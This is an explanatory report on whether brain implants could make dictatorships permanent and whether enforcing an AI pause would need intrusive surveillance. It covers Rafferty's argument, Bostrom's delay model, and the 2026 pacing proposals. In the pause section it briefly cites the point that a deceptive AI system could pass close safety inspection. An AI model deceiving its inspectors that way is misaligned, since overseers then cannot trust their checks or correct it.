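Implants are still slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 150 words a minute, but their accuracy has improved quickly. The UC Davis patient has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the patient has used the implant every day for two years without researchers present and works full time. Paradromics, an American implant company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had chatted with her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

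Few people have these devices. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has had just over 30 participants since its first operation in January 2024. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators have now allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device, but have not approved the implant.

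Nearly all these people wanted the decoding to work. An implant that decodes attempted speech reads the brain's instructions to the muscles of the mouth, which are very different from opinions. Decoding imagined speech comes closer to reading opinions. In the 2025 Stanford study, the implant sometimes picked up numbers that participants were counting silently, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers. Neuralink has also turned imagined speech into audible words, according to Myle in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, but it has not yet published the data in a journal.

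Reading an unwilling person's thoughts is harder. In 2023, researchers in Texas used a hospital scanner to recover the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. The software needed about 16 hours of recordings from each volunteer, and a version trained on one person hardly worked on another. Volunteers could also defeat it by silently counting or naming animals. By 2025 the researchers had cut the training to about an hour, so the need for long cooperation may not protect people for much longer, though thinking about something else might keep working after that.

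### What a machine can change in a brain

Doctors have used deep brain stimulation, which sends regular pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, to treat well over 160,000 people, mostly for Parkinson's disease. It can relieve tremors and sometimes severe obsessions, and researchers are testing it for depression. A few patients have become impulsive or started gambling. So a device can alter mood and motivation, but nobody has used one to implant or remove a political belief.

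Two-way devices for healthy people are still at the design stage. In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent for an interface made of living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes how cells grown outside the body would lie on the brain's surface and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the cells, and light would stimulate them. A patent does not require a working product, but it suggests where the company would like to go.

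### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Twentieth-century secret police terrorised whole countries without reading anyone's mind, but their regimes did not last. The economist Bryan Caplan considers whether this was inevitable or lucky in his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, extracts of which he posted on Econlib (2005) three years before the book came out. He argues that Hitler's regime lost a war, while the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because later leaders were less ruthless than Stalin and Mao. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. A reader summarising Caplan's view on Econlib calls this a "loss of nerve" that ended with Gorbachev.

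Caplan thinks a totalitarian state could last if it kept finding successors who believed in it, but that freer countries make this difficult. A regime that keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world will fall behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn about freer countries, some will stop believing in it. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and also world government, because it would leave no freer country for future leaders to learn about.

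Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000 at 5%, though he added on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would not last forever. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since a regime could meet Caplan's 1,000-year standard and still fall eventually.

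80,000 Hours also points out that better lie detection could help such a regime exclude anyone who is not a true believer. Suppose 50 of the 500 officials who might one day rule are secret sceptics. A brain test that caught 90% of the sceptics and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would remove 45 sceptics and 45 loyal officials. A dictator could easily do without those loyal officials, and the share of sceptics among the remaining candidates would fall from 10% to about 1% (five of 410).

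Gorbachev, however, seems to have been a sincere communist who wanted to repair the system. He would probably have passed a test for secret disloyalty. To screen him out, the regime would have had to test for open-mindedness, or keep testing its leader after he took power, and it is not clear who would have dared to do that.

### Rafferty's argument

Rafferty (2021), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, extends a worry about brain scanning that Caplan had mentioned only briefly. It imagines nearly everyone having such a device, active all the time. A government could use the devices to monitor thoughts and find a dissenter who had never told anybody their views. It could also use them to stimulate the brain. Software might detect hostility to the state and respond by causing pain, or dull the person's anger before they could act on it. The police could also implant a device in a captured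 rebel, who would then willingly lead them to the others.

Rafferty supports the claim about emotions partly with an experiment from the 1960s, in which José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Delgado thought he had reduced the bull's aggression, but other scientists suspected that he had only made it unable to charge straight. Punishment needs much less precision than persuasion, since pain is easy to cause. Governments can already cause pain, so the device would mainly let them do it automatically, to anyone, at the moment of the thought.

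If stimulation could guarantee loyalty, a dictatorship would no longer need to hide freer countries from its people, and nuclear weapons would deter those countries from invading. Rafferty concludes that dictatorships would then be permanent. Because democracies would still sometimes collapse into dictatorships, the whole world would eventually become totalitarian, one country at a time, without anyone conquering it.

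Some invented numbers illustrate this. If 5% of free countries become dictatorships each decade and 10% of dictatorships become free, about two-thirds of countries will be free in the long run. If dictatorships never become free, then of 100 free countries about 60 remain free after a century and eight after five centuries. This result depends heavily on the assumption that no dictatorship ever becomes free. If even 1% did each decade, about a sixth of countries would be free in the long run. Free countries might also become more stable, for example by using the same devices to check that their generals intend to obey the constitution.

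In 2020 Rafferty gave probabilities for the steps in the argument, but the published paper does not include these estimates. Each one assumes that the previous steps have happened, and the first three cover the next hundred years.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous kinds of device are developed and become popular | 70% | 85% |
| A government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
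| Such rule spreads to all the major powers | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches nearly everybody | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five, multiplied together | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Rafferty compared the result with Caplan's 5%, or about 0.5% a century if the risk is spread evenly. Rafferty concluded that even on the cautious estimate, the devices would nearly double the danger. But Caplan's figure already included risk from future technology, so the comparison counts some of the risk twice. Some of the regimes in Rafferty's third step might also have spread without brain devices.

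The cautious estimates are not very cautious either, since one of them is a 90% chance that a kind of regime that has never existed would last as long as humanity does. If the chances were 20% and 15% for the first two steps and 30% for the last, the total would be 0.04%, about 20 times lower than the original figure. Rafferty expected that figure to be right to within a factor of ten. The estimate seems more useful as a list of what would have to go wrong than as a probability.

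### Who would wear one

Mass control of this kind requires a large share of the population to have a device that is cheap, accurate and able to both read and stimulate the brain. No current device comes close to meeting these requirements. Implants are accurate but require brain surgery. Cheap headsets can detect little more than attention, drowsiness or brief signs of recognition.

Rafferty's second step requires control of roughly a fifth of a country's people, which means 10 million operations in a country of 50 million. If a surgical robot could do ten a day for 300 days a year, 1,000 robots would need more than three years. A rich dictatorship could perhaps afford this, but people would notice and have good reason to revolt before their turn came. A government would do better to wait until people had bought the devices for their own purposes and then take control of the devices. Billions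 of people already carry phones that record their movements, and few were forced to.

Brains also differ, so software trained on one person may work badly on another, particularly for complex thoughts. Someone punished for a thought might learn to think it in a way the software doesn't detect. AI could help solve these problems, but a ruler with AI that capable might already have automated police, in which case reading minds would add less to the ruler's power.

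These objections are much weaker when the targets are few. A regime that wants to screen its next generation of leaders, or interrogate a prisoner, can use expensive equipment and doesn't need the public to wear anything. Caplan's older, narrower worry is therefore more plausible, at least for the next few decades.

Regulators could slow the spread of dangerous devices by allowing implants only for medical use, as they mostly do now. Rafferty doubts that this would hold everywhere. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is scarce, but brain devices need no rare material, and any country could take apart a consumer product and copy it. Governments also tend to abandon inconvenient protections in a crisis. Rafferty suggests steering companies towards headsets that only read brain activity, but admits that good headsets might increase demand for implants. As a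 last resort, outsiders might disable implants with cyberattacks or an electromagnetic pulse, although the pulse would probably also damage equipment in nearby hospitals.

Brain devices might instead strengthen citizens by helping them learn or communicate faster, and so organise better against a bad government, though that would depend on equal access, as democratic transhumanists insist. Reliable lie detection could also work against rulers. A democracy could require its president to prove that he had no plan to ignore an election result, and countries could check one another's promises about weapons. But whoever already has power will usually decide who takes the test, and a dictator would require it of everyone but himself.

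### Laws that arrived early

Legislators have started to protect brain data while very few people have devices that collect much of it. This is unusual, and it makes brain data a small test of whether political reform can come before a technology is widely used.

Chile adopted the first of the new protections in October 2021, when it amended its constitution to say that scientific and technological development must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information it yields. The constitution binds the government as well as private companies, so on paper this is the strongest of these protections. But it leaves the detailed conditions and restrictions to ordinary legislation, so a hostile legislature could set weak ones.

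In August 2023 Chile's supreme court applied the amendment for the first time. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored recordings of his brain activity on its servers. Emotiv argued that it could use anonymised data for research. The court held that this required his specific consent, ordered the company to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. The case shows that an individual can enforce the right against a foreign company, but nobody has yet had to enforce it against the Chilean police.

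In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws generally require companies to get consent or let customers restrict how their data is used. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so a company that records moods for advertising might not be covered. Connecticut's law covers data from the brain and spinal cord but not from the nerves in the arm, which some wristbands can monitor indirectly.

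The state laws bind businesses, not the police or intelligence agencies, and a company can still hand over data in response to a warrant. The laws could limit government access indirectly, because agencies that buy records from data brokers cannot buy data that companies have not collected or may not sell.

Older rights may restrain police more. The American constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, though not from having to give a blood sample. The Supreme Court suggested in 1966 that a forced lie-detector test might count as testimony, but it has never ruled on brain recordings. In India, police used scalp electrodes for years to look for signs that suspects remembered a crime, and in 2008 a judge convicted a woman of murder partly on such evidence. Two years later the country's supreme court ruled that nobody could be forced to take the test. The ruling came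 after the technology was already in use, but it still limited what the police could do.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. The agency asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. The recommendation covers more countries than any of the other measures. It is not binding, although member states have to report on their progress. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

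None of these measures would stop a determined dictatorship. North Korea, for example, is a party to the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, which protects freedom of thought absolutely, even in a national emergency. The new laws can do more in countries where courts can still make governments obey the law, and where a future leader would have to repeal them in public.

Rules about how devices work might last longer than rules about who may see the data. A law could require an implant to decode speech inside the device, delete the raw recordings and let the wearer switch it off. A later government that wanted the recordings would then have to change the devices as well as the law. It might be able to do this with a software update, so the wearer would also need the right to refuse updates. The Stanford researchers who decoded imagined speech have tested a protection built into the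 device. Their implant decoded a participant's inner speech only after she thought of a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

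## Does slowing AI require an intrusive state?

Legislators had time to write early rules for brain data because so few people have brain implants. AI is spreading much faster, so putting political reform first might mean holding AI back until governments make the reforms. The usual proposal is a pause, an enforced halt or limit on the development of more capable AI. Critics reply that enforcing a pause would require the surveillance and central control that reformers fear.

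The critics are probably right about a worldwide ban that lasts for decades. Their argument is much weaker against limits on a few companies for a few months, and the main American proposals of 2026 are closer to such limits.

### Cheaper computers, more people to watch

The best-known version of the argument is Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), published two years before he helped found Mechanize. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Even a temporary pause might last, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, and a deceptive system could pass a close inspection. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the 2011 Fukushima accident, became part of a plan to close every plant.

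A long pause would need nearly every country to take part. Barnett compares a country that broke the pause to a tax haven. Governments have tried for years to get rid of tax havens and failed. A country that built advanced AI alone would have far more to gain than a tax haven does, since it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore thinks a long pause would probably need a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

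That government would also have to watch more and more people. Barnett expected that developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Better methods also reduce the amount of computing needed. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Barnett's later co-founders, estimated that this amount halved about every nine months for image recognition.

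Suppose a dangerous training run costs $1 billion today. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years and better methods halve the computing needed every nine months, the same result will cost about $2.5 million after five years and $6,000 after ten. The authorities would at first have to watch only a few companies, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with modest savings. To stop the methods from improving, they would also have to stop researchers from sharing ideas, which most people regard as free speech. Barnett concluded that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

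A ban would slow both trends, so costs would probably fall more slowly than in this example. Chip makers would have less reason to improve AI chips, and researchers could not test new methods on the largest machines. But much progress in methods comes from small experiments, which a ban on large ones would not prevent.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in September 2026. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years. The number of organisations that can afford AI of a given strength is therefore growing quickly, and a regulator that wanted to control such AI would have to keep extending its reach. Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software, and observes that regulatory agencies tend to expand even when the technology they regulate stays the same.

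One answer is to regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time and relax the rules for everything else. Hanson thinks this would fail if the rules held the leaders back, because everyone else would catch up and fall under the rules too. He considers even the word "pause" misleading. There is little sign that a reliable way of controlling AI is close, so regulators could stay worried for a very long time. A delay might still help without any breakthrough if companies are rushing and neglecting safety methods they already have.

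Both men accept that a serious enough danger could justify drastic measures. Barnett would even prefer a global police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

### Thiel and the one-world state

Barnett and Hanson explain why enforcement might grow. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has a theory about why the public would accept it. In *Part II*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discusses two early-1900s works of fiction in which the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. Neither author explains convincingly how the Antichrist gains that power.

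Thiel argues that fear could lead people to accept a world government. Since 1945 they have been able to imagine weapons that could end the world, so a leader who talked constantly about that danger could offer world government as the only protection. To stop anyone from programming dangerous AI, he says, such a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". It would also have no rival to check its power, and Thiel compares it to an East Germany that no one could escape.

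Governments do use emergencies to gain powers, and people can worry about that without sharing Thiel's theology. But his main reason for saying people should worry more about a world state than about a catastrophe is that hardly anyone worries about a world state now. That may be a good reason to study the danger, but it is not evidence that a world state is the larger danger. Thiel also argues that a society without growth would become nastier and more autocratic. According to *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his views, he regards AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation.

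Thiel has since turned the argument on AI safety researchers. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe cast these researchers as unwitting helpers of a future dictator, because they call for worldwide treaties and moratoriums. Lichtenberg objects that the dictator in the essay looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith once its supporters are said to be serving the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interest does not make him wrong, but his warning about surveillance is slightly awkward because he co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments.

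Barnett and Hanson's reasoning suggests how a government could end up watching every keystroke, as Thiel fears. As long as AI of a given strength is expensive to build, a limit on it affects few people. As computing gets cheaper, more people can build such AI, and the authorities must inspect smaller machines in more countries, eventually including the computers people use to write private letters.

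### From data centres to bedrooms

Companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A site with 100,000 of these chips uses at least as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide from satellites or the power company. Inspectors could check the site's power use, count its chips and examine records of how much computing each job used. These inspections would threaten trade secrets more than personal privacy. The same buildings may hold customers' emails and chatbot conversations, but inspectors would not need to read these to measure a training run, and the law could forbid them from doing so.

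If smaller sites became dangerous, the authorities would have to track every advanced chip. They could start at the factory, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them. Owners, including universities, hospitals and small businesses, might have to register their chips and report sales, much as they do with cars. Registration would be a mild intrusion, but a requirement for regular authorisation to keep chips working, as in Buterin's plan for a soft pause, would be more serious, because whoever gave the authorisation could switch off the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party.

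Controlling home computers would be far more intrusive. Suppose a country has 100 million computers that could run a forbidden program. Inspecting each for an hour a year would take about 55,000 full-time inspectors, so the government would probably require monitoring software instead. That software might need to see nearly everything on the machine, including messages before the owner encrypts them, to tell a forbidden program from a permitted one. AI could read the software's reports cheaply. Barnett quotes a still more extreme possibility that Bostrom once described, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the video and audio in real time.

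How soon enforcement reaches homes depends on what the law restricts. A limit on training new frontier models could affect only large data centres for some years, but a limit on using models people have already downloaded would affect small businesses and homes straight away.

### How far nuclear controls are a guide

Supporters of a verified slowdown often compare it to nuclear arms control. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, though the company gave few details. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main agreement in 1987 and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Inspectors visited missile bases and kept watch outside one factory in each country, and nobody had to search private homes. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

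International inspectors also check that countries do not divert uranium from power stations to weapons. A few hundred inspectors cover most of the world, and ordinary citizens hardly notice them. The system has failed several times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people once expected.

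For now, frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in one useful way, since both require scarce materials and large, conspicuous buildings. But this resemblance will weaken because, unlike enriched uranium, AI of a given capability gets several times cheaper to produce every year and can be copied onto a memory stick. Better training methods are also harder to detect than underground nuclear tests, which seismometers can pick up from another continent. AI chips have thousands of harmless uses, which makes them harder to restrict. The countries with the most advanced AI would also have to accept the same limits as everyone else, whereas the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the barriers to controlling self-improving AI "extraordinary"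 and says Anthropic has understated them.

Other bans have lasted a long time without a police state. Barnett mentions the moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which began in 1958 and became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning. But such tests are easy to detect, and human cloning would make few people rich. A long ban becomes intrusive when the forbidden activity is cheap, profitable and easy to hide. AI development is profitable, and it is becoming cheaper and easier to hide.

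### How long a delay is worth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, leaving enforcement aside at first. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Waiting gives the surgeons time to improve, but the patient may die in the meantime.

His basic model has four variables:

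- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, since the average person has about 40 years left.
- *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1,400, on the assumption that medicine could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old.
- *p*₀ is the chance that launching now would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.

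The best time to wait, in years, is then:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, launching at once is best under the model. Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The formula then gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would cut the risk by roughly two more percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, who would each have had an 81% chance of living to enjoy the new medicine, so the loss would about equal the gain. If the risk started at 20% instead, the best wait would be only eight months.

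The 9.4-year figure changes, though not enormously, when Bostrom adds other considerations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, but falls to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. It rises again, to 8.4, if people benefit less from each extra year the longer they live.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. Very long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. He also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers could learn much more about safety once they had the finished system to study, so a pause of months or a few years at that point should achieve more than the same delay now. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system is built and slowly after that.

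Many people would refuse to launch a system with a 19% chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's model, the risk is worth taking because a 1,400-year life is so valuable. On these assumptions, launching immediately at any risk below 97% would be better than never building superintelligence. If people gained only 20 extra years of life, that limit would fall to 33%. The model also counts only people who are already alive, and Bostrom acknowledges that someone who cared about all future generations might prefer a very long delay. He also says that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

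The model also leaves out political freedom, but this can be added fairly easily. If someone considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, a 30% chance of tyranny added to a 20% chance of extinction makes the total risk 50%. If safety work and political reform together reduce that risk by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 9.4 years. If they reduce it by only 1% a year, launching at once is best. A delay therefore helps the reform-first view only if governments use the time to reform.

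### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that his model does not by itself support any policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong, and he lists 14 ways they could. In one, which is the critics' main fear, governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and the world becomes more totalitarian. In another, an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it and the danger of a coup is greater.

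He lists several other ways a pause could go wrong. AI work might move underground or to less scrupulous countries, and parties to an international agreement might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards. The pause might become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits. It might also come too early, so that people dismiss it as pointless and refuse to pause later. During any pause, the world would remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.

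The remaining items are mostly political. Regulators might produce paperwork instead of safety. Warnings might lose credibility if nobody heeded them and no disaster followed. A pause might cause a recession and make people fight over what was left. The campaign for a pause might radicalise some supporters, unite AI companies against safety researchers, or intensify the race between countries by drawing attention to how important AI is.

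Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new state powers and ends when a competitor catches up. He sees more danger in a government moratorium, including a greater risk that a leader uses AI to seize more power. An international ban with proper inspections might avoid exempting the military, but it could become permanent, and its enforcement system might grow into a global tyranny.

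The exemption for national security matters most to people who put political reform first. They consider the army more dangerous than private companies, and a law with this exemption would restrain only the companies.

### Limits that stay small

Those who favour slowing AI have a good answer to the claim about police states. The longer a limit lasts, the more developers it has to cover. In the earlier example, the cost of a $1 billion training run fell to $6,000 in ten years, but in 90 days it would fall only to about $740 million. A regulator could let the frontier advance after each delay and raise its threshold to match, so that it never had to inspect anyone except the largest developers. This also answers much of Hanson's objection, because smaller developers would have little time to catch up before the leaders moved on.

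Legislators can also write an end date into the law. Ideally, the limit would lapse automatically unless they voted to renew it, instead of lasting until the regulator decided it was no longer worried. An end date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. Congress gave section 702, the foreign-intelligence power, an expiry date and has repeatedly renewed it. But each renewal has at least forced a public debate, and the 2024 renewal tightened the rules for the FBI.

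The other reply is that unrestrained AI could produce worse control than the limits would. A government with automated police and cheap surveillance would not need a pause on AI as an excuse to control people. A modest limit might also prevent a disaster of the kind that Drago and Laine warn would make people accept much more concentrated power. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the limit would reduce the danger, and inspecting data centres, for example, would do little to stop a president from buying obedient robots.

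### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People in this debate call this slowing "pacing". According to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

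Amodei joined the call in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The law would also set "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

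Anthropic has started with smaller steps of its own. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. This delay is close to the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, and it suggests that a few weeks can be useful without a scientific breakthrough.

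The 60 to 90 days would delay progress by less than their full length. Suppose a company normally produces a new frontier model every six months. If all research stopped for 90 days, the next model would take nine months. But researchers could continue working with the previous model during the wait, so the delay would be shorter.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen report. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy in September and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Some people who want stricter regulation distrust Amodei too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the AI race and asks whether the industry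 should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day.

Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which favour the leaders unless the law exempts small developers. The waiting period would set the leader back if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's voluntary rule, because rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. If every large developer had to wait, the leader would keep its place. The details of the law would therefore be a better test of the charge than Amodei's motives.

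None of these measures comes close to watching everybody's keystrokes, but they are not equally harmless.

| Measure | Who would come under scrutiny | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing AI development | Probably large data centres at first | Low, if they measure computing without reading data |
| Risk assessments and outside tests | AI developers | Very low |
| Evaluators inside companies | Developers' staff | Moderate for staff, low for the public if customers' conversations are off limits |
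| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Developers' research teams | Low |
| Government power to block training or releases | AI developers | Little surveillance, but considerable power over companies |
| A worldwide ban lasting decades | Eventually, owners of home computers | Very high |

The power to block training deserves the most suspicion. An administration that had already punished Anthropic for criticising it could use the same power against the next critic, or approve only companies that accepted its terms on surveillance. Published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger. Screening for misuse could affect more people than the waiting period would. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers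 improve. These classifiers examine ordinary customers' conversations, including both their requests and the model's answers. A law that required such checks should also limit how long companies keep the results and when the police may see them.

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, which would require no new state powers, but such an agreement may be illegal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust law exists for good reason, since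 companies that agree to hold back a product can also keep its price high. But if the subscribers win, it will be harder for the companies to slow down together without a government order.

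## Can political reform come first?

Even if AI development slowed down, governments might not use the extra time to reform. In the best-known historical cases, reform came decades after the technology that made it necessary, and partly because people could still riot, refuse to serve or find out what officials were doing. Governments have adopted a few rules early, but most were narrow and required little sacrifice from powerful people.

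### Why laws tend to arrive late

The sociologist William Ogburn called this delay cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). Inventions accumulate because each one gives people more to build on. The laws and customs that govern their use change more slowly, so for a time they fit the inventions badly. One of Ogburn's examples was industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, it was fairly reasonable to make an injured worker prove in court that the employer was at fault. Fast machinery made accidents common and blame hard to assign. But most American states did not make employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault until the 1910s, decades after factories and railways had spread across the country.

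The law did catch up in that case, and workers were better off afterwards. Reform-first writers fear that a society might never catch up if it adopted AGI before reforming.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington asked what happens to a country during such a lag. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), he tried to explain the coups and revolts that had accompanied rapid modernisation in Asia, Africa and Latin America. People who move to cities and learn to read make new demands, and weak parties, courts and legislatures cannot handle them. He summarised the argument in three ratios:

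- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ opportunities to move up = political participation
- political participation ÷ strength of political institutions = instability

Nobody can put exact numbers into these formulas, but they show what Huntington would probably have expected from AI. If AI put millions of educated people out of work, frustration would rise while opportunities shrank, and both changes would push people into politics. Unless institutions grew stronger, the country would become less stable.

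That argument supports strengthening institutions early, but it helps the reform-first view less than it seems to. Huntington cared more about whether a government could govern than about whether anyone could restrain it, and he counted the Soviet Union among the effectively governed countries. A dictator with automated police might meet his standard. He also worried that crowds would be too strong for the state, which is the opposite of the reform-first worry.

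David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why legislators cannot easily avoid the lag by acting early. They can change a technology easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Some doctors warned about it almost at once, but they could not prove that small doses hurt anyone. The evidence was much stronger by the 1970s, but by then oil companies and carmakers had spent half a century designing their products around lead. The United States did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996.

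Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies they could easily reverse, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His dilemma is also less severe for threats to civil liberties than for many other dangers, such as lead, whose exact effects on children's brains nobody knew in 1923. People have known for centuries what tends to happen when one person commands the only army.

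Some rules have been made before the technology they limit was in use or widespread. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that no laboratory keep a human embryo alive for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, and scientists did not get close to the limit until 2016. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there, and several governments have protected brain data while few people have implants. These rules were simple, and hardly anyone lost much by them. A rule that stopped a president from commanding a robot army alone would meet stronger opposition, because the president would lose power.

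### Britain's long wait for the vote

Richard Arkwright built his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament passed its first major voting reform 61 years later, in 1832, and didn't extend the vote to nearly all men until 1918.

| Act | Who mainly gained the vote | Approximate electorate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men in towns | 500,000 to 800,000 |
| 1867 | Working-class householders in towns | 1.4 million to 2.5 million |
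| 1884 | Working men in the countryside, including many miners | 3 million to over 5 million |
| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 | 8 million to 21 million |

Workers without the vote were useful, numerous and angry, but that was not enough to win reform quickly. In 1819 a huge crowd gathered in Manchester, a town of about 100,000 people with no MP of its own, to demand reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed more than a dozen people, and Parliament responded by restricting public meetings. In 1842 the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote, presented a petition with more than three million signatures, and the House of Commons refused to hear them.

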